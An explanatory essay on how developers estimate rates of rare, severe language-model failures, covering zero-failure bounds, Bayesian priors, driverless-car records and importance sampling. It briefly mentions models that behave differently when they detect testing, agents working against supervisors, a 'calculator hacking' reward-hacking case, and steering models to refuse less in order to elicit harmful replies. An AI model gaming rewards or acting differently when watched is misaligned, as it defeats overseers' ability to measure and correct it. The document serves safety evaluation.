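# Getting timely and representative feedback on rare, high-stakes AI behaviour

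## Why rare failures leave evaluators without feedback

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, test each new model before releasing it. They look for undesired behaviour such as giving out instructions for making weapons, deceiving users about what the model has done, or, in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), working against the people who supervise them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that training has made such behaviour much less frequent without eliminating it. Some of the remaining failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size, but too serious to leave until they show up in use.

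Much of the difficulty comes from scale. According to Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a model in use may process billions of queries a day. Evaluators inside and outside the developer therefore have to estimate how a model will behave across billions of queries from its behaviour on thousands.

### Safety judgements as forecasts

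Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model will delete a user's files without permission in fewer than one task in a million. Even if it is based on tests, this conclusion is a forecast, because it is about tasks nobody has yet given the model. Forecasters improve when they learn how things turned out. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. If it did, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it rained on 45% of those days, the forecaster can recalibrate by raising later figures to match.

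Both depend on outcome feedback, which is information about what a system did, or what its behaviour led to, that someone can compare with the earlier judgement. In the example of the deleted files, the evaluator is forecasting a prevalence, the share of conversations, turns or tasks in a stated population in which a behaviour occurs. Prevalence depends heavily on the unit and the population. If conversations average ten messages, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million messages occurs in about one conversation in a million. It may be far more common among the few users who work with sensitive files.

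Few safety evaluations produce forecasts that can be checked. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures. Benchmark authors sometimes present this proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour, but it is the observed frequency on those prompts. To turn it into a forecast, an evaluator must also know how often comparable situations arise in use. Yu and colleagues calculate that, when this is taken into account, two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

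In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They recorded their predictions before looking at the rates in real use, then compared the two. An evaluator who does this repeatedly can learn whether they tend to guess too low or too high.

When events are very rare, though, even prompt and honest feedback does a poor job of separating good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose an evaluator puts the rate of file deletion at one in a million tasks, but the true rate is one in 100,000. A run of 10,000 tasks will still finish without a failure about 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the evaluator were right. A clean run is therefore almost as likely when the forecast is wrong as when it is right, and it sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

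### Five ways in which feedback fails

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right action, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. They retell the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for spotting typhoid fever early. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was invariably right, because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. He had plenty of feedback, and all of it misleadingly confirmed his skill. To tell whether an environment is kind or wicked, they compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. For an AI evaluator, the first setting is a test or a set of stored conversations, and the second is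 the future use of the model.

A test can miss a rare behaviour simply because it has too few prompts. For example, 10,000 prompts will almost certainly produce no case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million messages.

Feedback can also arrive late. If a coding assistant writes a security flaw into a program in March and an attacker first exploits it in November, the assistant's developer spends eight months making decisions as if the code were sound. The feedback delay is the time between a behaviour and the moment when someone who can act on it learns of it. A developer that replaces its models every few months may have already withdrawn the model by the time it learns of the flaw.

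In other cases the sample is unlike real use. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release tests as a mix of prompts that developers choose because they are difficult, adversarial or high in severity, so the failure rate on them differs from the rate ordinary users will encounter. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. A prevalence estimate needs a representative sample, one in which every case in the population of interest has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

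A fourth difficulty is that an earlier decision can hide the outcome. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who judges a hiring test by the performance of the people it led the firm to hire, and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, when a safety filter blocks a question about toxic chemicals, the developer does not learn what the person asking would have done with the answer. This is called selective feedback, and it can enter a dataset unintentionally. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations, but excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of sharing data for training, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of everyday use, but an estimate of misuse from the same sample would miss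 the banned accounts, where misuse is presumably most common.

Finally, evaluators may see an outcome without recognising it as a failure, much as the typhoid physician saw every outcome and misread them all. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a behaviour that its researchers call "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by a route the trainers did not intend). Only a later analysis by Williams and colleagues showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before release.

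More data helps with the rarity of failures, but with few of the other problems here. Hogarth and colleagues note that larger samples may not help when the setting where people learn differs systematically from the one where they apply what they learned, and that it is unclear how to correct for missing observations. Evaluators who collect ten million blocked requests instead of ten thousand learn no more about what would have happened if the model had answered.

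### A worked example at the scale of ChatGPT

People send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI (2025). Chatterji and colleagues measured an average of 2,627 million a day on the consumer plans over a week in June 2025. Liu and colleagues still use 2.5 billion in 2026, which is a conservative round number and probably too low by now. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and more than 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI has also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

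Take a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 10 million, and assume one reply to each message. The expected number of cases a day is 2.5 billion divided by 10 million, or 250, which is one roughly every six minutes. Now let an evaluator draw 10,000 prompts at random from the same traffic and give each to the model once. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.001,

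or 0.1%. Of every thousand evaluators who ran such a test, 999 would on average see nothing. To have an even chance of a single case, an evaluator would need about 7 million prompts, and a single case is a poor basis for a rate. Liu and colleagues reckon that an event with a probability of one in 100,000 takes on the order of a million samples to estimate reliably; in the same proportion, one in 10 million would take about 100 million.

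The shortage continues after release because the 250 daily cases have to be found among 2.5 billion messages. A developer that reviewed a random million messages every day would find one case every ten days on average. Williams and colleagues analysed approximately 1.3 million conversations from four releases, labelling one reply in each, and a collection of that size would contain 0.13 cases on average. Finding a case also depends on the judge (the person, classifier or language model that labels whether an output shows the behaviour) recognising it.

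The 0.1% figure holds only for prompts drawn at random from real traffic. Evaluators usually choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, which can greatly raise the chance of seeing a failure. It can also leave the chance at zero, for instance if the behaviour appears only in a language the test didn't include. Either way, evaluators can't directly infer from the number of failures how common the behaviour is in real traffic.

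### Known and unknown behaviours

In the example so far, the evaluator knows what to look for. Whether an unknown behaviour exists is a separate question from how often a known one occurs, and good evidence on one can be nearly useless for the other. To estimate a rate, an evaluator needs a definition of the behaviour, a judge that applies it consistently, and a representative sample. To discover a new behaviour, the evaluator needs broad coverage and a person or program able to notice something that nobody described in advance. The sample doesn't have to be representative, because one confirmed case is enough to show that the behaviour exists.

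Williams and colleagues audit a model's simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any they find to the list before they finalise the judge's instructions and estimate rates. Before the GPT-5.4 comparison, they also registered the hypothesis that no novel misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%, or three cases in 100,000, the level they expected to be able to detect. An audit that finds nothing new is hard to interpret without such a threshold. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below 0.003% would occur about 75,000 times daily.

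Benchmarks mostly cover known risks. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, five cover phenomena that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers rarely consider, and two target entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues think this imbalance creates unwarranted confidence. It is partly a result of the format, since a fixed list of prompts with a fixed scoring rule is poorly suited to finding unexpected behaviour, and a count of benchmarks leaves out the open-ended searching that developers do by other means. Still, a model could get excellent scores on all 170 and have a serious fault that none of them covers.

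Once somebody has described a behaviour, evaluators can go back and count it in stored conversations. Williams and colleagues did this when they applied their 20 categories to earlier models in the GPT-5 series. This lets evaluators recover feedback that everyone missed at first, provided that the developer kept the records.

### Why severity changes how much feedback is enough

Safety engineers describe risk by the likelihood of a failure and the severity of its consequences. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Severity affects which failures deserve attention first, and it also determines whether evidence from use can come in time to help.

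Suppose the behaviour that occurs 250 times a day is an insult to the user. The developer can release the model, collect complaints, study up to 1,750 cases after a week, change the model and see whether the number falls. Early forecasts of the rate can be quite wrong without much harm, because the outcomes soon correct them. If the behaviour is instead a complete and usable set of instructions for a biological weapon, the first case may do the harm the forecast was meant to help prevent, so correcting the forecast after that case would be too late. Anthropic similarly says that tests that miss rare failures lose most value where a single failure could be catastrophic. A developer that cannot tolerate even one failure has to judge the risk before one occurs, using some other kind of evidence.

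At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT receives about 900 billion a year. To keep the chance of even one answer leading to such harm in a year below 1%, such answers would have to occur in fewer than about one in 90 trillion messages, which is far too rare for evaluators to detect by testing randomly drawn prompts. The tolerable rate of dangerous answers is higher, since a person still has to act on an answer before it does harm, and most will not or cannot. But how much higher depends on how often a dangerous answer leads to harm, and there is very little outcome feedback on that either.

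One response is to multiply likelihood by severity and compare the products. Yu and colleagues do this for a medium-sized platform and estimate an annual liability on the order of $10,000 under typical assumptions about severity. The method suits recurring harms that money can compensate for, but it suits irreversible harms much less well. Many small accidents can produce the same average annual loss as one disaster, but the developer can learn from each small accident, whereas what it learns from the disaster comes too late to prevent the harm.

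Evaluators of rare and severe failures therefore combine evidence from several sources, each of which involves observing something different.

| Kind of evidence | What evaluators observe |
|---|---|
| Record without failures | The number of tests or tasks that a system has completed with no failure |
| Targeted sampling | Outputs from a sampling method that makes rare ones come up more often |
| Worst-case forecasting | The chance of a bad output for each prompt in a small set |
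| Red-teaming | Failures that people or machines provoke on purpose |
| Replay of real conversations | An unreleased model's replies to messages from past users |
| Monitoring of live traffic | A released model's behaviour in current use |
| Early signals | Quicker or more frequent events that stand in for the outcome |
| Incident reports | Failures and near misses that somebody noticed and reported |
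| Studies of human judgement | How closely people's stated probabilities match what happened |

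## What a record without failures can prove

Developers often support a safety claim with a long run of tests or real tasks in which nothing went wrong. Such a run sets an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't show that the rate is zero. Calculating the limit takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a failure in one trial, where a trial is a single test, conversation or task. Assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

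(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. If one failure occurs, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Suppose an evaluator draws a million conversations at random from real use, each consisting of one message and one reply, and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as three per million, which at ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would mean 7,500 failures a day. To lower that upper limit to one in 10 million, the evaluator would need 30 million conversations without a failure. The previous section gave a rate of one in 90 trillion for answers that each lead to catastrophic harm. Supporting that rate would take 270 trillion conversations without a failure, or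 about 300 years of ChatGPT traffic.

Small tests can miss much higher failure rates. A model that passes all 500 prompts of a benchmark could still fail on 0.6% of similar prompts. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, so readers rarely see this uncertainty.

The 95% means that software with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. It is easy to misread as the probability that the true rate is below the bound, but calculating that probability also requires a judgement about which rates were plausible before testing began.

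### Failures that nobody notices

The rule assumes that someone would notice every failure. If people or software would notice only a share s of them, each trial produces a noticed failure with probability s × p. Putting s × p in place of p in the same equation gives

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If reviewers would catch one failure in five (s = 0.2), 10 million conversations with no reported failure give the same bound as 2 million checked perfectly. That bound is 3 divided by 2 million, or 1.5 per million, compared with 0.3 per million with perfect detection. If reviewers would catch only one failure in 50, the bound is 15 per million. If they would catch none, there is no bound, however many conversations they read.

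A lack of reported failures is therefore evidence only in proportion to the chance that someone would have noticed one. An absence of complaints is good evidence that a chatbot seldom insults its users, who can recognise an insult, but poor evidence that a coding assistant seldom writes subtle security flaws, which most users would not spot. Evaluators also need to estimate s independently, because it can't be worked out from a clean record (the section on live traffic covers judges' errors).

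Software engineers have a related idea called testability. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe it informally as the chance that testing will make a faulty program fail. A thousand passes are strong evidence against a fault that would normally show itself within the first hundred runs, but weak evidence against one that needs an unusual combination of inputs that the tests are unlikely to produce.

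### When trials are not independent

An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a million outputs. If the failure depends mostly on chance in the sampling, all million may count as independent trials, which gives a bound of three in a million. But if some prompts nearly always trigger the failure and the rest never do, repeating a prompt adds almost nothing. The evaluator then has about 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is three in 1,000.

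Salako and Zhao use a simple model to describe intermediate cases. Each test has the same overall probability of failure, x, and λ is the probability that another failure comes straight after a failure. The chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, a failure does not affect the next test, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n as before. When λ equals 1, it reduces to 1 − x, the chance of passing a single test. Such a system either always fails or never does, so passes after the first add no evidence.

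For values in between and a small x, the 95% bound is about 3/((1 − λ)n). With λ at 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so there are a tenth as many runs for a test to hit, and ten million tests give about the same bound as one million independent ones.

According to Salako and Zhao, it is reasonable to assume that uses of a system are independent when the system and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Separate chats with a language model come close to this if the model carries nothing over from one to the next. An agent that works on one project for days does not reset between steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows, so it is safer to count projects than steps.

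### Tests that differ from real use

The bound applies only to the population from which the trials came. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

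A small gap in coverage can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator's sample leaves out the 1% of conversations in which users upload files. A clean record provides no direct evidence about these conversations, so every one of them could go wrong, and the overall failure rate could be 1%. Ten billion more trials from the other 99% would not rule this out, and the evaluator would learn more from 1,000 conversations with files.

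### Why an update restarts the count

A clean record also applies to only one version of a system, so strictly speaking, n goes back to zero when engineers repair a fault that testing has revealed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most mathematical models of this process assume that repairs work. But a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. In their view, the only way to become confident that this hasn't happened is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

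This is awkward for language models, which developers update often. Further training can change very many of the internal values that determine a model's replies, so an update meant to improve one behaviour may affect others. Suppose the old version completed 30 million trials without a failure and the new one has completed a million. An evaluator who treats them as the same system gets a bound of about 0.1 failures per million trials, but that figure relies entirely on the argument that the versions are alike. Counting only the new version's trials gives a bound of 3 per million, which is thirty times higher.

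Repeated testing and repair make software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures of a command and control system during testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

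### Why testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and it would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

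Requirements this strict come from the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of critical aircraft systems, which are usually limited to one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program to the required reliability, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

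The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers working separately can make the same mistake. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, shared failures among 27 versions of a program were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli calculate that versions could share a failure every 10 million hours and still probably get through a century of testing without one. An evaluator who took that result as evidence of independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Developers who put a filter behind a language model make the same assumption if they multiply the two failure rates, but a request worded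 to make the model fail may also make the filter fail.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates when a system receives inputs slowly in use and testers can run through them quickly. A popular chatbot is in a less favourable position because it also receives an enormous number of messages in use. By the rule of three, a developer needs 3N trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the next N messages will produce fewer than one failure on average. A person or a program also has to judge the output of every trial.

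Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest targets. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low rates of dangerous failure that nobody can demonstrate.

### Adding earlier evidence

One response is to use what evaluators knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, an evaluator starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it from the results. The choice of prior matters a lot when the results contain no failures. If the evaluator initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n trials without a failure, the probability that another n will all pass is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about 50% when n is large. With this prior, a year without failures gives only about even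 odds of a second one at the same level of use.

A more favourable prior gives a better result, but few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses, of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet a strict safety standard.

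A clean record can raise confidence in a claim only if the evaluator starts with a belief stronger than the claim itself. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, and beforehand is only 50% confident that it is. The least favourable prior puts half the probability exactly at one in a million and the other half just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely in both cases, so confidence stays at about 50% however long the test runs.

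Now suppose that the evaluator has grounds for a 50% belief that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. Writing θ for this belief, a for the stricter rate and b for the target, the lowest possible confidence after n clean trials is

θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

After three million clean trials, an evaluator with a starting belief of 50% can be at least 94% confident that the rate is below one in a million. With a starting belief of 10%, the same record supports only 62% confidence. The difference comes from what the evaluator could justify believing before the test.

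For conventional software, Salako and Zhao list formal analysis of the code, past operation and the history of similar systems as possible grounds for a prior. The history of similar systems is probably the most useful for a language model, because its behaviour is hard to derive from its code. This history can also help when a model is updated. If an evaluator is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets it too. The evaluator still needs evidence for the 90%, such as a comparison of the two versions on the same prompts.

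Salako and Zhao add doubts about independence to the calculation. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the failure rate is above the target and that failures come in one unbroken run. A clean record is nearly certain in that case as long as the rate is fairly low, so testing barely reduces the 5%. Even after a billion trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate meets the target can't rise much above 95%. When they applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system, they found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

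Some researchers object that the method can be too pessimistic, because the least favourable prior may be one that nobody believes. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* proposes ways to reduce excessive conservatism, but also suggests that regulators can treat very conservative results as a warning about claims that rest on weaker reasoning.

### The mileage of driverless cars

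Driverless cars are an unusually complete example because their developers count miles and crashes, and we can compare their record with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing this with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). It would take 100 cars about 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so matching the human rates for those would take much less driving, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

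These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. It would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of about the human level to within 20%, and about 11 billion to show that the cars' death rate is 20% below that of humans. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before sale by test-driving alone.

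Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since come close to the first of these distances. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, except for expected deaths, which are calculated by applying the 2013 national death rate to the same mileage.

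| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Deaths alone | about 3 | no separate figure | too few miles |

The mileage is more than enough to compare injury crashes. It is also enough to draw a conclusion about serious injuries and deaths combined, since human drivers would have had dozens of such crashes over the same distance. It is not yet enough for deaths alone. About three deaths would be expected at the national rate, so cars only as safe as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of recording none. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it has published the human benchmarks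 it plans to use when it has.

The peer-reviewed evidence covers less driving. The latest journal article that Waymo lists for this comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. Waymo uses the same published methods for its newer figures and releases the data for others to check.

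Waymo's comparison also has to account for unreported crashes and differences in where people and its cars drive. US regulators estimate that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are on those measures. It weights the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. The results still exclude motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts have similarly pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

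The 271.3 million miles also cover many releases of software and hardware. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each release, and that most of the miles are recent. The combined record is good evidence about the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Waymo therefore uses separate tests and a written safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to decide whether a new release is ready. Before it had driven enough miles to measure a death rate, Waymo also studied fatal crashes in simulation. Its researchers reconstructed crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

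## Experiments that estimate rare outputs by targeted sampling

By the rule of three, an evaluator who samples at random needs about 30 million trials with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10 million. Targeted sampling can require far fewer trials. The evaluator makes the rare output more common by a known amount, counts how often it appears, and adjusts the count for the increase. Physicists and financial analysts have used this method for decades, and researchers began applying it to language models around 2024.

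Most of this work deals with one source of rarity, the randomness in how a language model writes its replies. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has just calculated. The same prompt can therefore produce many different replies, a few of which may be harmful. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled reply to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour.

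### What a single reply can miss

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without using any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. For each request, they collected the one reply produced by always choosing the most probable next token, then 10,000 replies by ordinary random sampling. A separate model, trained to score harmfulness, judged the replies. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

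| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on about five of the 313 requests (1.6%) with one reply per request, and on about 232 with 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe with one reply per request, also failing on 1.6%, but with 10,000 the two models' failure rates were ten percentage points apart.

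A request counts as a failure even if only one reply in 10,000 was harmful, so the 74.0% doesn't measure how often a user would get a harmful answer. The figure is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, which the section on live traffic covers. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one in 10,000 harmless replies would mark about 63% of requests as failures even if every reply were harmless.

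The experiment required more than 15 million replies, yet it could barely detect a probability of one in 10,000 for any one request. Detecting lower probabilities this way would soon require too many replies to be practical.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses two models. The target is the model whose failure rate the evaluator wants to know, and the proposal is an altered version that fails much more often. The evaluator samples k replies from the proposal and calculates

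estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) / k, where w = p/q

For each reply, h is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not. The weight w is p/q, where p is the chance that the target would write exactly that reply and q is the chance that the proposal would. If the proposal is 2,000 times as likely as the target to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a hit.

Suppose the target's true failure rate on some prompt is one in 10,000, and the proposal fails in 20% of samples. The harmful replies then have an average weight of 0.0001 divided by 0.2, or 0.0005. An evaluator who draws 500 samples from the proposal will see about 100 harmful replies. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. With 500 samples from the target itself, the evaluator would expect 0.05 harmful replies. They would most likely see none, and could conclude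 only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply the target can. Some proposals give much steadier estimates than others. The ideal one would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, and one sample would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing that rate, so researchers look for an approximation.

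Angell and colleagues shift the target model's internal activity as it writes, so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces harmful replies more often, but those replies look less like the ones the target would write. To limit the difference, they blend the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the opening of the reply. They use an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to find the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

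With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates agreed with their brute-force estimates from 10,000. Across all their experiments, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also tried the method on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer fault.

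Brute-force sampling could check these results only down to a rate of about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request for which it had found no harmful replies. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The method also gives estimates far below one in a million for some prompts, which 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm.

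### Why long replies make the weights unstable

A model's probability of writing a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for each token. The weight is therefore a product of one ratio per token, and small differences build up. Suppose the proposal gives each token of some harmful reply 10% less probability than the target does. The weight is about 190 after 50 tokens and more than 10^22 after 500. If the proposal instead gives each token 10% more probability, the weight after 50 tokens is below 0.01.

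Uneven weights can make an estimate wrong almost every time, even though it is unbiased. Suppose the target can fail in two ways on the prompt with a true rate of one in 10,000. A tenth of its failures are crude harmful answers and the rest are subtle ones. The proposal produces crude answers in 20% of samples, but subtle ones only once in 10 million. An evaluator who draws 500 samples will nearly always see about 100 crude answers and no subtle ones, and will estimate the rate at one in 100,000, ten times too low. About once in 20,000 repetitions, a subtle answer will appear with a weight of 900 and push the estimate to 180%. These rare overestimates bring the average over all repetitions up to the true rate, although no single estimate is close to it.

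In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage. Evaluators usually check for uneven weights by calculating an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. But this calculation uses only the weights they have observed. In the example, the 100 crude answers could have nearly equal weights, and the check would not reveal the problem.

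### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

To test whether a method works on very rare events, researchers need to know the true rates. Measuring the rate of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion replies. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier studies lacked reliable reference values. Those studies compared their estimates with a handful of observed hits, relied on a model as judge, or used scores whose extreme values nobody had verified independently.

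They also criticise the usual measure of accuracy, the average squared relative error. An estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. A method that nearly always underestimates can therefore look good until one of its rare, huge overestimates turns up. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement by this measure. Instead, they report how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repetitions.

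They solved the first problem by studying events whose rates they could calculate. In most of these events, one chosen token appears somewhere in a short continuation of a prompt. A model calculates a probability for every possible token at every step, including the ones it doesn't pick. Researchers can add up the chosen token's probabilities along ordinary replies, up to its first appearance, to work out how often it would appear without waiting to see it. For the rarest events, this gave reference values with a standard error of about 1%.

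Iterative Unalignment builds a proposal by retraining a copy of the target model. It needs no examples of the rare event, which are hard to find. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 replies. Training then makes the chosen token more probable, while penalising the copy for moving away from the target's behaviour. The penalty gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven and weakens when they are even enough.

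Yang and colleagues tried this on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples from the trained copy were typically enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each copy takes another 38,400 replies and extra computation, which reduces the overall saving to about 950-fold for the same accuracy. The saving for events in this range stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level and reply length they plotted.

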